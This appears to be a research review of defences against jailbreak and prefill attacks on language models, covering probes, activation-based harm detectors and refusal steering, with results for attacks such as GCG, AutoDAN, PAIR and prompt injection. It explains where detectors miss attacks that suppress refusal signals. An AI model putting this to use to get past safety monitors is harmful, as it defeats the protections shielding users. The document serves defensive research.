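Zhang and colleagues tested both variants with much longer prefills than earlier studies used. They fine-tuned a GPT model to comply with harmful requests, and its answers averaged more than 3,500 tokens. They then forced other models to continue from the first part of these answers. The table gives Gemma 2 9B's refusal rates, in per cent, on four sets of harmful requests after a 500-token prefill.

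| Defence | AdvBench | JailbreakBench | HEx-PHI | StrongREJECT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.4 | 0.0 | 1.3 | 0.0 |
| Training on refusals after harmful openings | 58.1 | 56.0 | 47.0 | 61.3 |
| Asking whether the answer is harmful | 99.2 | 95.0 | 95.0 | 98.7 |
| Header, rethinking | 90.8 | 85.0 | 79.2 | 93.6 |
| Header, linear probe | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.7 | 100.0 |

The second row uses Qi and colleagues' training method, which gave much less protection here than against their own short prefills. A direct question worked better than rethinking on all four sets, so the header is not the only way to bring out the model's recognition of harm. However, the team found that such questions worked poorly on reasoning models.

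The probe flagged nearly all prefills of up to 2,500 tokens in nine open models, even though it was trained on answers of at most 500 tokens. It may have done this partly by detecting the style of a jailbroken GPT model, which wrote both the harmful training answers and the test prefills. The harmless training answers came from other sources.

The prefills also stopped in the middle of harmful answers, so they do not show whether the header signal would persist after a harmless conclusion, which is where SafeProbing lost its signal.

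Zhang and colleagues also tried rethinking on Claude Sonnet 4, a commercial model from 2025 whose interface does not expose activations. With harmful prefills alone, its refusal rate fell as the prefills grew longer, to between roughly 0 and 15 per cent. The team then added another assistant message after the prefill. It contained only the word "assistant", because the interface does not accept empty messages. This raised the refusal rate to at least 90 per cent at every prefill length tested. The added message presumably inserts a new header into the text the model reads, but the team did not compare it with a message containing a different word.

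### Attacks through the prompt

Prompt attacks are a better test of the probe because the attacked models write the harmful answers themselves. Zhang and colleagues used optimised suffixes (GCG), AutoDAN, PAIR and TAP, which searches a branching tree of reworded requests. They checked every 25 tokens and counted an attack as successful if no check led to a refusal. The table shows the average success rate (%) of the four attacks on 50 AdvBench requests. Granite Guardian is a separate safety classifier from IBM.

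| Model | No defence | Asking the model | Rethinking | Linear probe | Granite Guardian |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 47.0 | 2.0 | 4.5 | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 76.5 | 0.5 | 19.5 | 2.0 | 0.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 72.0 | 0.5 | 7.5 | 2.0 | 0.5 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 95.0 | 62.5 | 31.5 | 5.0 | 0.0 |
| Ministral 8B | 98.0 | 35.0 | 60.0 | 2.0 | 0.0 |

The low attack success rates with the probe make it unlikely that it recognises only the style of the GPT model. Its weakest result was against optimised suffixes on Qwen, where 16 per cent of attacks succeeded. Granite Guardian did better on four of the five models, so the small amount of compute the probe needs is a stronger argument for it than its accuracy.

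The effectiveness of rethinking depends much more on the model. It worked well on the two Llama models, but most attacks on Ministral still succeeded. On Gemma, it cut AutoDAN's success rate from 92 to 6 per cent but left PAIR at 26 per cent and TAP at 34 per cent. A reworded request may still look acceptable to the model after the restart, which would fit HARC's finding that PAIR weakens the harmfulness signal at the prompt. On Qwen, however, optimised suffixes were the hardest attack to stop.

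### After further fine-tuning

Companies often fine-tune a chat model for a new purpose, which can weaken its refusals even when the training data are harmless. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma 2 9B on Alpaca, a set of ordinary instructions. In the version that had been trained to refuse after harmful openings, the refusal rate on 100-token prefills fell from about 90 to 10 per cent within 50 training steps. The linear probe still flagged more than 99 per cent of these prefills after 1,000 steps. Fine-tuning on harmful answers lowered the probe's rate to about 90 per cent.

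The probe was less reliable against prompt attacks on the fine-tuned Gemma. AutoDAN's success rate rose from 2 per cent before fine-tuning to 34 per cent after 100 steps on Alpaca and 50 per cent after 500. The fine-tuning was stored in a small set of removable weights, so the team could switch them off while computing the header's activations. This reduced AutoDAN's success rate at 500 steps only to 38 per cent and raised that of optimised suffixes from 18 to 36 per cent. On Llama 2, AutoDAN's success rate never exceeded 4 per cent after the same harmless fine-tuning.

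Harmful fine-tuning did less damage on Gemma, where AutoDAN's success rate peaked at 20 per cent. The scoring may explain why, because an attack counts as successful whenever no check stops the answer, even if the answer is useless or harmless. A model fine-tuned on ordinary instructions may produce more such answers than one trained to be harmful. Without a separate judgement of the answers, the 50 per cent figure could overstate how much harmful text the probe missed.

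### The header and the last generated token

A defender could read the activation of the last generated token without inserting the header. Zhang and colleagues trained probes at both positions on the same answers. Validation accuracy at the header exceeded 99.5 per cent and was consistently higher than at the last generated token in every model family. In a two-dimensional plot of Llama 3.1's activations, harmful and harmless answers overlapped at the start. As the answers grew longer, they separated at the header but remained mixed at the last generated token.

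The last generated token can be any word, which can distort the reading, as in Kwon's test with harmless openings. The header avoids this problem because its words never change. But this can't fully explain the header's stronger signal, because an inserted line break is equally constant and gave a weaker one. The model probably gathers information about the conversation at the header to plan its answer, but it is unclear whether it gathers information about harm in particular. Comparing the results with probes for an unrelated property, such as the language of the answer, would help to settle this.

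A detector can still make use of generated tokens if it combines several of them. *Closing the Activation-Cone Blind Spot* (2026) averages activations over the first few generated tokens and uses a probe on the average to stop standard prefill attacks. Averaging should reduce the influence of any single word, so other probes that read the answer directly may still work despite the poor result for the last token.

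### Latent refusal or a content classifier

Of the four versions, rethinking gives the best evidence of latent refusal, because it requires no training and the inserted header does not tell the model to refuse. By contrast, *ShallowDefend* reports that forcing the decision "REFUSE" before the reply made models answer safely every time, even before any training, but this shows only that they follow the decision. Rethinking also rarely made Gemma refuse harmless requests, with refusals in no more than 0.6 per cent of cases on any of seven ordinary benchmarks.

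However, the refusal may not have been active before the interruption. Zhang and colleagues tracked seven internal features associated with refusal in one harmful answer by Gemma 2. These were almost inactive throughout the harmful text and rose sharply at the inserted header. Yang, Zhao and Li (2026), in *J-Anchor*, found a similar pattern with prefill attacks. By the end of the prefill, the refusal signal had fallen to its level on harmless requests, while the harmfulness signal had weakened but was still detectable. The model seems to keep enough information about harm to refuse again, even though the refusal signal doesn't stay active throughout. HARC measured strong refusal signals during jailbroken answers, but it studied prompt attacks and computed its directions differently.

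The untrained disclaimer test detects a harmfulness signal. A model can assign high probability to the words "illegal and unethical" because it recognises the text as harmful, without any tendency to stop writing. This may not depend on safety training, because descriptions of crimes in ordinary text are sometimes followed by similar warnings. The untrained test worked almost as well on Mistral as on Qwen, although Mistral refuses plain harmful requests far less often. Running the test on a base model would show how much safety training contributes, but Zhao and colleagues do not report doing so.

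The linear probe is a content classifier, and fine-tuning on labelled answers moves SafeProbing towards being one too. Zhang and colleagues argue that the probe uncovers the model's innate sense of harm, but the model may not act on the information the probe detects. In a distilled DeepSeek model, rethinking often failed to produce a refusal even though the probe flagged nearly every prefill. On Ministral, 60 per cent of prompt attacks got past rethinking, but only 2 per cent got past the probe. A defender can therefore use a probe to detect harmful answers in models that refuse poorly, but needs labelled examples and access to activations.

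## Classifiers that read internal activations

A classifier can read the activations that the model already computes for every token, without inserting text into the answer. Most of these classifiers read activations from the prompt, so they can block a request before the model writes anything. They differ in which tokens and layers they read, and in whether they detect harm, refusal or signs of a known attack.

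### A probe on the last prompt token

The simplest detector applies logistic regression to a single activation. Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar (2026), in *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour*, first rescale each number in the activation to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 across the training prompts. The probe then computes:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−(w · z + b)))

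Here z is the rescaled activation, and training sets the weights w and the constant b. The software flags the prompt if the score exceeds a threshold.

Because jailbreaks weaken the refusal signal at the last prompt token, a detector that reads only this token can miss them. Hu and colleagues tested a detector that projects this token's activations onto a fixed difference-of-means direction. They set its threshold to flag 10 per cent of the harmless prompts in XSTest. On Qwen2.5 7B, it caught 50.4 per cent of plain harmful requests but none with an optimised suffix. On Llama 3.1 8B, it caught only 13.3 per cent of the plain requests and 0.4 per cent of those with a suffix. The suffix clearly suppressed the signal in Qwen, but in Llama the threshold already worked poorly on plain requests.

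A detector adds protection only if it catches requests that the model would otherwise answer. Mishra and colleagues compared detectors with the refusals of 15 open models on requests that had been reworded, made persuasive or put in jailbreak-style wrappers. They set each threshold so that the detector flagged exactly as many harmless prompts as the model refused. Detectors that read the last prompt token caught 44 per cent of harmful prompts, while the models refused 32 per cent.

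The extra detections must come from prompts that the team counted as answered. Suppose a model refuses 32 of 100 harmful prompts, and a detector flags 26 of those plus 18 of the other 68. The detector catches 44 in total, despite missing six that the model refused. When Mishra and colleagues examined the answered prompts behind the gain, they found that the models had often hedged, left out the harmful content or declined in words missing from the team's list of refusal phrases. Part of the gain therefore came from errors in scoring refusals, in cases where the models had not been fully jailbroken.

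The team also tested whether the detector responds to the request or to the model's own decision. For two models, A and B, they took only the prompts that one refused and the other answered. Let a be the AUROC with which A's detector separates the prompts A refused from those it answered, and let b be the same figure for B:

disagreement score = a + b − 1

If both detectors responded only to the wording, they would rank the prompts identically, so if a were 0.6, b would be 0.4 and the score would be zero. A positive score means each detector follows its own model's refusals. For comparison, the probability that a model opens with a refusal word scored 0.45 on one set of prompts and 0.49 on another. Detectors at the last prompt token also followed their own model's decision, and the team could not distinguish them from refusal directions.

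Such a detector can catch a request that the model nearly refused, but it will tend to miss one that the model is fully willing to answer, which is the result an attacker wants from a jailbreak.

### Latent Guard and the end of the request

Latent Guard reads the last token of the user's instruction instead, where *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* found that activations group by harm. At every layer, the software compares the activation h with the mean activations of harmful and harmless training prompts:

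score = average over layers of [cos(h, m_harmful) − cos(h, m_harmless)]

The guard flags a prompt if the score is zero or higher. For example, differences of −0.02, 0.05 and 0.03 at three layers average to a score of 0.02, so the guard would flag the prompt. The operator can then cut off the model's response. For each model, the training set contains only 100 harmful requests that the model refused and 100 harmless ones that it answered.

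Latent Guard was 75 per cent accurate on persuasion prompts that had jailbroken Qwen2, compared with 17.8 per cent for the safety classifier Llama Guard 3 8B. Each detector used its own threshold, so some of the gap may arise because Latent Guard flags prompts more readily. However, it also did well at recognising harmless requests that the model had wrongly refused, which a detector that flagged nearly everything could not do.

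Latent Guard did much worse in the retest by Mishra and colleagues. They trained a classifier only on counts of words and word pairs, giving more weight to those that are rare across prompts. It ranked harmful prompts above harmless ones better than the original Latent Guard did in all 15 models. Logistic regression on activations at the same token also beat Latent Guard, but it did only about as well as a classifier given sentence embeddings of the same examples, which are vectors from a small, separate text model. Detectors at this position also caught fewer harmful prompts than the models refused, and failed on persuasion prompts, where the original results had looked strongest. The two tests used different prompts, since the original included only attacks that had succeeded.

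The retest supports the claim that the last instruction token carries a separate signal. In the disagreement test, scores at that token were largely independent of each model's own refusals. A simple correlation would have been misleading, because Llama Guard 3's scores were more strongly related to the models' refusals than Latent Guard's were, even though Llama Guard 3 has no access to those models. The disagreement test cannot rule out a tendency to refuse that all the models share, which would also produce a score near zero.

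Latent Guard therefore uses a harmfulness signal that is at least partly distinct from the refusal signal. But if a text classifier can learn as much from the same examples, the signal is not evidence that the model can detect harmful requests whose wording would hide them from other classifiers.

### Refusal words in the middle layers

Jiang, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *HiddenDetect*, look for refusal words instead of a direction learned from labelled prompts. Their detector protects models that accept images as well as text. At the end of its computation, a model multiplies the last activation by a matrix to obtain a score for every token in its vocabulary. HiddenDetect applies the same matrix to earlier layers:

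1. List the tokens that are common in the model's refusals of harmful image prompts, such as "sorry" and "cannot". Add any refusal words that appear among the five highest-scoring tokens at any layer.
2. Build a vector r with one entry per token in the vocabulary, equal to 1 for refusal tokens and 0 for all others.
3. At the last prompt token, compute the cosine similarity F between each layer's token scores and r.
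4. On a few safe and unsafe prompts, measure how much higher F is for the unsafe ones. Keep the range of layers from the first to the last at which this gap exceeds the gap at the final layer.
5. For a new prompt, compute the area under F across that range, and flag the prompt if the area exceeds a threshold.

For three layers with similarities of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.2, the area is (0.1 + 0.3)/2 + (0.3 + 0.2)/2 = 0.45.

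HiddenDetect's average AUROC over four test sets was 0.922 for LLaVA, 0.903 for CogVLM and 0.826 for Qwen-VL. The best alternative, which reads gradients, reached 0.798, 0.776 and 0.721. HiddenDetect did better on the image-based set MM-SafetyBench (0.910 to 0.997) than on XSTest (0.762 to 0.868), where the harmless prompts sound alarming.

The gap between unsafe and safe prompts was usually largest in the middle layers and shrank towards the end. A defence that uses only the final token probabilities, such as Park and colleagues' diagnostic, may therefore miss part of the refusal signal. Jiang and colleagues also found that jailbreaks weaken the signal and make it peak in later layers. Attacks succeeded more often when the peak came late. HiddenDetect depends on the refusal signal that remains, so it may be least reliable against the most effective attacks.

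### Two concepts for one jailbreak

Zhang, Zhai and colleagues (2025), in *JBShield*, use one direction for harm and another for the jailbreak itself. They call the first the toxic concept and compute it from pairs of harmful and harmless prompts. The jailbreak concept comes from pairs of jailbreaks and plain harmful prompts. In both cases, they subtract the activations of each pair at the last prompt token, then use singular value decomposition to find the direction that accounts for most of the differences. For a new prompt with activation h, the two similarities amount to:

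s_toxic = cos(h − m_harmless, v_toxic)

s_jailbreak = cos(h − m_harmful, v_jailbreak)

JBShield flags the prompt only if both similarities reach their thresholds. A plain harmful request should reach only the toxic threshold, so JBShield leaves the model to refuse it on its own. JBShield measures each similarity at the layer where the two groups of prompts are least alike. Each threshold maximises the true-positive rate minus the false-positive rate on a calibration set.

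JBShield's average accuracy was 0.95 across five models and nine attacks, with only 30 jailbreak prompts for calibration. The calibration and test prompts came from the same collection of attacks, so this figure measures accuracy on attacks already used in calibration. Adding calibration prompts did not consistently improve accuracy. On Mistral 7B, going from 10 to 30 prompts of each type raised accuracy on PAIR from 0.55 to 0.84, but lowered it on jailbreaks collected from the internet from 0.90 to 0.84.

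To interpret the directions, the team found which vocabulary tokens each one favoured. In Mistral, the toxic direction computed from suffix attacks favoured "caution" and "warning", which suggests that the model still registered harm. The jailbreak direction favoured "character" and "persona" for AutoDAN, "translate" for requests in Zulu and "decode" for requests in Base64, so this half of the rule often detects the form of the attack. Under the Puzzler attack, which only hints at the harmful request, even the toxic direction favoured no words about harm, but JBShield's accuracy was still 1.00. A detector can evidently recognise a jailbreak without a readable sign that the model has registered the harm.

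### Combining refusal with other features

Goren, Katz and Wolf (2026), in *AlignTree*, combine a refusal signal with classifiers that can learn curved boundaries between harmful and harmless activations. The detector works in four steps:

1. Project the last prompt token's activation at each layer onto Arditi and colleagues' refusal direction.
2. Run a set of support vector machines (SVMs) on activations at the first three and last five prompt tokens. Each estimates the probability that the prompt is harmful.
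3. Give the projections and probabilities to a random forest, which averages the outputs of 50 small decision trees.
4. Block the prompt if the forest's score exceeds a threshold.

For a model with 32 layers, the team trains 8 × 32 = 256 SVMs and keeps the 16 that are most accurate on validation data. With the 32 projections, the forest receives 48 numbers. The threshold maximises:

F = 1.04 × precision × recall / (0.04 × precision + recall)

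Precision is the share of flagged prompts that are harmful, and recall is the true-positive rate. The formula gives higher scores to thresholds that raise few false alarms, even if they miss many attacks. For example, a threshold with precision 0.95 and recall 0.60 scores 0.93, while one with precision 0.80 and recall 0.95 scores 0.80.

Goren and colleagues also trained forests on each type of feature alone. The table gives attack success rates (%) on MalwareGen, which contains requests for malicious code, and PromptInject, which contains prompts telling the model to ignore its earlier instructions.

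| Model | Attack set | No defence | Refusal projections only | SVMs only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | MalwareGen | 91 | 89 | 33 | 4 |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | PromptInject | 50 | 52 | 46 | 41 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | MalwareGen | 9 | 5 | 2 | 5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | PromptInject | 43 | 44 | 20 | 18 |
| Gemma 3 12B | MalwareGen | 24 | 21 | 26 | 10 |
| Gemma 3 12B | PromptInject | 50 | 54 | 37 | 40 |

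The refusal projections gave little protection on their own, as one might expect, since jailbreaks suppress that signal at the last token. Combined with the SVMs, they helped on MalwareGen for Qwen and Gemma. On Llama, the SVMs provide almost all of the protection, so AlignTree works there mainly as a classifier of harmful prompts.

AlignTree did better on PAIR and AutoDAN. On the small Qwen model, it cut PAIR's success rate from 51 to 6 per cent and AutoDAN's from 48 to 0 per cent. The forest's training data included other examples of both attacks, so the weaker PromptInject results are a better guide to how it would handle unfamiliar attacks. AlignTree caused no additional refusals on four sets of common-sense and science questions, but few of those questions could be mistaken for harmful requests.

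### Scanning layers and tokens for a peak

The detectors above read fixed positions, usually near the end of the prompt. Causal tracing had led Hu and colleagues to expect the strongest signal just after the harmful word, whose position varies. Their detector, SALO, therefore searches the whole prompt:

1. Stack the activations of all prompt tokens at about a third of the model's layers, such as layers 5 to 15 in Llama 3.1 8B.
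2. Slide small filters over this block. Each covers three neighbouring layers and two, three or five neighbouring tokens, and gives a high output where the activations match a pattern it has learned.
3. Keep only the highest output of each filter.
4. Combine these peaks into a score between 0 and 1, and flag the prompt if it exceeds a threshold.

Leaving out a rescaling step, the calculation is:

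peak_k = max over layers and tokens of max(0, output of filter k)

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−(w₁ peak₁ + … + wₙ peakₙ + b)))

The team trained SALO on about 5,500 harmful and harmless prompts, after removing those marked as jailbreaks and those longer than 400 tokens. It then set every detector's threshold to give a 10 per cent false-positive rate on XSTest. The table shows the percentage of harmful inputs flagged, with the linear probe's figure before SALO's.

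| Model | Plain requests | Prefill | Optimised suffix | AutoDAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 99.0 / 99.0 | 96.5 / 99.4 | 82.9 / 88.3 | 99.2 / 98.8 |
| Mistral 7B | 98.7 / 99.0 | 68.1 / 99.4 | 71.0 / 96.5 | 32.0 / 98.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 93.4 / 98.3 | 87.3 / 98.8 | 64.2 / 85.4 | 98.8 / 100.0 |

SALO and the linear probe differ most on Mistral under AutoDAN, where SALO flagged 98.8 per cent of prompts and the probe flagged 32.0 per cent. The probe did about as well as SALO against AutoDAN on the other two models, so the Mistral result is not typical. SALO outperformed the probe more consistently on optimised suffixes, but a simple filter for improbable text caught every suffix attack on all three models. That filter missed most AutoDAN prompts on Qwen and all of them on Mistral.

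On Mistral, the linear probe also had a higher XSTest AUROC than SALO (97.0 per cent compared with 93.2 per cent). How well a classifier separated short harmful questions from harmless ones therefore did not predict how well it worked against jailbreaks.

### Why the maximum matters

Hu and colleagues tested SALO's design by changing one part at a time on Llama. When they averaged each filter's outputs instead of taking the maximum, AutoDAN detection fell from 100 to 0 per cent, even after they recalibrated the threshold. Detection of suffix attacks fell only from 85.4 to 75.4 per cent, and of prefills from 98.8 to 96.4 per cent.

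Dilution would explain this pattern. Suppose a filter outputs 8 at one position and 0 everywhere else. The average is 0.8 over 10 positions and 0.02 over 400, but the maximum is 8 in both cases. AutoDAN surrounds the request with a long role-play text, so the average falls most on its prompts.

The shape of the filters mattered much less. A version that read one layer and one token at a time still caught 98.0 per cent of AutoDAN prompts and 80.0 per cent of suffix attacks, and it did slightly better than the full detector on plain requests. SALO's success is therefore better evidence for a strong local signal than for a trajectory across layers and tokens.

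Taking the maximum could cause false alarms on long prompts, because each filter has more positions where a high value could occur. XSTest consists of short questions, so the 10 per cent threshold does not show how often SALO would flag a long, harmless role-play prompt. One of Hu and colleagues' baselines, which averaged activations over the prompt and projected them onto a fixed direction, apparently reacted to the format of the attacks. It flagged every suffix, prefill and AutoDAN attack on Llama and Qwen, but only 31.7 and 25.8 per cent of plain harmful requests, and its XSTest AUROC was no better than guessing. Testing SALO on harmless requests in AutoDAN's format would show whether it does the same.

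### Layers, training data and transfer

SALO is robust to moderate changes in the layers it reads. On Qwen, moving the window from layers 10–20 to 8–18 lowered the XSTest AUROC only from 94.6 to 93.9 per cent, but narrowing it to layers 10–15 lowered it to 86.0. On Llama, using layers 3–12 reduced AutoDAN detection from 100 to 90.8 per cent. *LLM Safety From Within*, by Jiao, Liu and colleagues, presents SIREN, a detector that does not require choosing a window by hand. It uses linear probes to find informative neurons across the model and learns how much weight to give each layer. SIREN detects harmful content, not refusal.

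Training data can cause larger failures. Mishra and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Schwarz in which the AUROC of activation probes fell to between 0.59 and 0.69 when harmful and harmless prompts shared a topic. Other work they cite found that last-token probes had learned to react to trigger words.

Explicit wording can also make a detector look more useful than it is. In a 2026 study by Karne, safety classifiers and activation monitors flagged refused requests 1.1 to 6.4 times as often as answered ones. Karne attributes this to openly harmful wording, which makes a request easier both to refuse and to detect. A high detection rate on plain requests may therefore come mostly from requests the model would have refused anyway.

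### Reading the first tokens of the answer

A probe can also wait until the model has begun to answer. *Closing the Activation-Cone Blind Spot* proposes this rule for its response-time probe:

halt the answer if w · h_mean + b exceeds a threshold

Here h_mean is the average activation of the first five generated tokens at one layer. The paper pairs the probe with AlphaSteer, a defence that steers activations while the model processes the prompt. AlphaSteer is meant to handle attacks in the user's message, and the probe to handle prefills.

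The experiments behind this proposal no longer count as evidence. In November 2026, the paper's author, Subhadip Mitra, reported errors in the evaluation code and stated that the empirical results are unsupported. These results include the finding that the probe stops standard prefill attacks and those on how the choice of layer and training data affects transfer to other prefills.

Mitra maintains a theoretical argument that does not depend on the experiments. If a defence intervenes only when an activation at one layer lies outside a region typical of harmless text, an attack that keeps the activation inside that region will get through, however often the defence checks. This is close to true by definition, and without the withdrawn measurements it does not show that prefill attacks keep the activation inside that region. The argument also applies to the response-time probe, which treats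 activations on one side of a linear boundary as harmless. Waiting for the answer may still help, but five tokens may be too few for harmful instructions to appear, as in the ReNeLLM answer that opened with a harmless sentence.

According to *Closing the Activation-Cone Blind Spot*, earlier work reports that activation probes have been deployed on Gemini 2.5 Flash, a commercial Google model. Such probes need not depend on latent refusal, because an operator can train one on any category of labelled text, including requests that the model has never learned to refuse.

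## Steering activations toward refusal

Activation steering changes a model's activations so that the model itself refuses a harmful request, whereas a detector flags the request and leaves the operator to cut off the answer. Adding a refusal vector can make the model refuse very reliably, even under a jailbreak, but it is difficult to do this without affecting harmless requests.

### Adding a vector to the first tokens

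The simplest method adds the same vector v to the activations h for every request, h′ = h + αv. The defender has to choose the layer, the strength α and the tokens whose activations to change. A small α may have no effect, while a large one can make the text incoherent.

In *Always Refuse*, Borah, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2026) add the vector only during the first few steps of the answer. For Llama 3.1 8B, they computed it from activations at the first token of the answer, using about 3,900 safe and 3,900 unsafe prompts. They chose layer 20 from the middle and later layers because it separated the two groups best. This criterion doesn't measure how well adding the vector at a layer causes refusal.

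The method was tested on 2,000 harmful and 210 harmless prompts from WildJailbreak, all written in the style of jailbreaks. Steering reduced the attack success rate from 51.9 to 31.3 per cent, and refusals of harmless prompts rose from 5.2 to 7.1 per cent, about four prompts. A system prompt telling the model to act responsibly reduced attack success only to 47.3 per cent. The steered model still tended to answer technical requests, such as those about chemical mixtures, when they had a plausible innocent purpose.

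Steering only the start of the answer fits Kwon's finding that early tokens matter most for restoring refusal. The two-page abstract doesn't give the steering strength or the number of steps. It defines the vector as the safe mean minus the unsafe mean, but adding that vector should make refusals less likely, so the team presumably reversed its sign in practice.

### Why a constant push catches harmless requests

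Suppose a model refuses whenever an activation's projection onto the refusal direction exceeds 5, and steering adds 3.5 to each projection. The following values are invented.

| Request | Before | After | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful request | 7.0 | 10.5 | Still refused |
| Jailbroken request | 2.0 | 5.5 | Now refused |
| How to kill a Python process | 3.0 | 6.5 | Now refused |
| Cake recipe | 1.0 | 4.5 | Still answered |

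The push adds the same amount to every request's projection, so it cannot change their order. Any push that stops the jailbreak also blocks the Python question, which started closer to the boundary. If a better jailbreak lowered its own projection to 0.5, the defender would have to add more than 4.5, which would also block the cake recipe.

Sheng, Shen and colleagues (2025) measured this effect in *AlphaSteer* by applying a constant push to three models. Llama 3.1 8B resisted all seven of their jailbreaks, but it answered only 4.0 per cent of the harmless XSTest requests, down from 92.4 per cent. Qwen2.5 7B also resisted every attack and still answered 71.6 per cent of the XSTest requests. But the push also damaged its performance on requests that do not sound harmful, cutting its score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 96 to 1 per cent.

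### Steering only when a condition matches

One remedy is to add the refusal vector only to requests that look harmful. Lee, Padhi and colleagues (2024), in *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering*, use a condition vector c to decide when to steer and a separate vector v to cause refusal:

h′ = h + f(s) αv

Here s is the cosine similarity between h and its projection onto c, and f is 1 if the condition is met and 0 otherwise. Leaving out a non-linear step that the team applies to the projection, this similarity simplifies to:

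s = |h · c| / (|h| |c|)

Harmful prompts can have high or low values of s, because the absolute value does not show which way h points along c. An automatic search therefore chooses the layer, the threshold and whether harmful prompts lie above or below it. In the chat model Hermes 2 Pro, the method steers when s at layer 7 is below 0.048.

To find c, the team compared the model's activations on 4,050 harmful prompts, covering 45 categories, with those on ordinary instructions, and took the direction along which the two sets varied most. To find v, it paired 100 instructions with 100 typical openings of refusals and of compliant answers. Once the condition is met, the software adds v for the rest of the answer.

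On Hermes 2 Pro, the method raised the refusal rate from 19.3 to 83.3 per cent for harmful prompts and from 1.0 to 2.4 per cent for harmless ones. An operator can also combine conditions, for example to refuse both hate speech and legal questions, or reverse one so that the model answers only health questions. But these tests used plain requests, not jailbreaks, and few of the harmless instructions would have sounded alarming.

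Conditional steering did less well in later comparisons. In Sheng and colleagues' test, three models that used it solved none of the mathematics problems, apparently because the condition misclassified the problems as harmful requests. Conditional steering can also miss harmful requests. Zhao, Guo and colleagues (2025) found in *AdaSteer* that it raised the average defence success rate only from 41.4 to 42.0 per cent on Qwen2.5 7B and from 30.3 to 34.1 per cent on Gemma 2 9B. They argue that jailbreaks resemble harmless requests too closely to trigger a condition based on plain harmful ones.

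### Scaling the push to the request

AdaSteer adjusts the strength of the push for each request instead of switching it on or off. It uses two directions, both computed at the last prompt token:

r = mean(refused harmful) − mean(answered harmful)

q = mean(answered harmless) − mean(answered harmful)

The direction r points toward refusal and q points toward harmlessness. The software measures how far a new activation lies along each one, starting from the mean m of the harmful requests that the model answered. It then calculates two strengths:

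λ_r = w_r [(h − m) · r] + k_r

λ_c = w_c [(h − m) · q] + k_c

h′ = h + λ_r r + λ_c c

The vector c, which encourages compliance, is the projection of q onto r. Zhao and colleagues fitted the weights w and constants k by finding how strongly each training request needed to be steered, then tuned them on a small set of jailbreaks separate from the test prompts.

Their measurements on Llama 3.1 8B show why position along r alone is not enough to decide how hard to push a prompt toward refusal. Ordinary AlpacaEval instructions averaged −51 along r, further from refusal than prompts with an optimised suffix, which averaged −26. A rule based on r alone would therefore push the ordinary instructions harder. Along q, however, the ordinary instructions averaged 6 and the suffix attacks −17. AdaSteer gave the ordinary instructions a compliance strength of 0.22, which largely cancelled the push toward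 refusal. The suffix attacks received only 0.01, too little to have the same effect.

The table shows the results in per cent. "Refusal push only" leaves out the compliance term. The third column covers seven jailbreaks and the fourth covers harmless requests that sound alarming. The last column shows how often a judge preferred the model's answers over the original model's, where 50 means no difference.

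| Model | Defence | Defence success | Harmless requests answered | AlpacaEval win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | None | 44.6 | 94.4 | 50.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Refusal push only | 91.6 | 74.4 | 45.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | AdaSteer | 91.9 | 97.8 | 50.0 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | None | 41.4 | 95.0 | 50.0 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Refusal push only | 92.9 | 79.6 | 36.4 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | AdaSteer | 91.7 | 91.1 | 48.4 |
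| Gemma 2 9B | None | 30.3 | 86.3 | 50.0 |
| Gemma 2 9B | Refusal push only | 92.1 | 90.2 | 33.1 |
| Gemma 2 9B | AdaSteer | 85.9 | 92.8 | 48.3 |

(For Llama without a defence, the paper prints an average of 38.1 per cent, but its figures for the individual attacks average 44.6.)

The refusal push provides most of the protection, and the compliance term limits the damage to ordinary answers. Because c is a projection onto r, both pushes act along the same line, so AdaSteer uses two directions to assess a request but only one to steer the model. This may explain why replacing c with a reversed refusal vector made fairly little difference. After the replacement, defence success on Llama was 92.1 per cent and the AlpacaEval win rate was 47.0 per cent.

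### Leaving harmless activations unchanged

AlphaSteer replaces the fixed vector with one computed from the activation itself:

h′ = h + λΔh

The matrix Δ should map harmless activations to roughly zero and harmful ones to the refusal vector r. For the first goal, Sheng and colleagues collect harmless activations as the columns of a matrix H_b and find the directions along which their components are close to zero. These directions span the approximate null space of H_b. They then build a matrix P that projects activations onto this space, so that PH_b ≈ 0.

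They then set Δ = WP and choose W to satisfy two aims, where H_m holds harmful activations and every column of R is the refusal vector:

minimise ‖WPH_m − R‖ + a‖WP‖

The first term makes the update for harmful requests resemble r, and the second discourages large updates. W can be calculated directly, without repeated training steps.

Suppose, for example, that harmless activations all have the form (x, 0) and a typical harmful one is (3, 2). P sets the first number to zero and keeps the second. If W turns (0, 2) into the refusal vector r, the method adds all of r to the harmful activation and nothing to (5, 0). It adds a tenth of r to an unusual harmless request at (5, 0.2). Zeroing the first number protects harmless requests, but it also means that a jailbreak that produced (3, 0) would not be steered toward refusal.

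In a real model, a large sample of harmless activations varies at least slightly in almost every direction. Sheng and colleagues therefore treat the smallest variations as zero, so the method leaves harmless activations nearly, but not exactly, unchanged.

AlphaSteer was tested on jailbreak versions of 100 harmful requests. The table gives percentages, with defence success averaged over seven attacks. For Llama, these averages differ by up to three percentage points from those printed in the paper, because the printed averages do not match the paper's figures for individual attacks.

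| Model | Defence | Defence success | XSTest answered | GSM8K correct | AlpacaEval win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | None | 49.4 | 92.4 | 81 | 50.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Constant push | 100.0 | 4.0 | 65 | 10.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Conditional steering | 83.1 | 90.0 | 0 | 31.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | AlphaSteer | 92.7 | 91.2 | 84 | 48.1 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | None | 20.6 | 97.2 | 96 | 50.0 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Constant push | 100.0 | 71.6 | 1 | 4.5 |
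| Qwen2.5 7B | Conditional steering | 67.3 | 93.6 | 0 | 26.9 |
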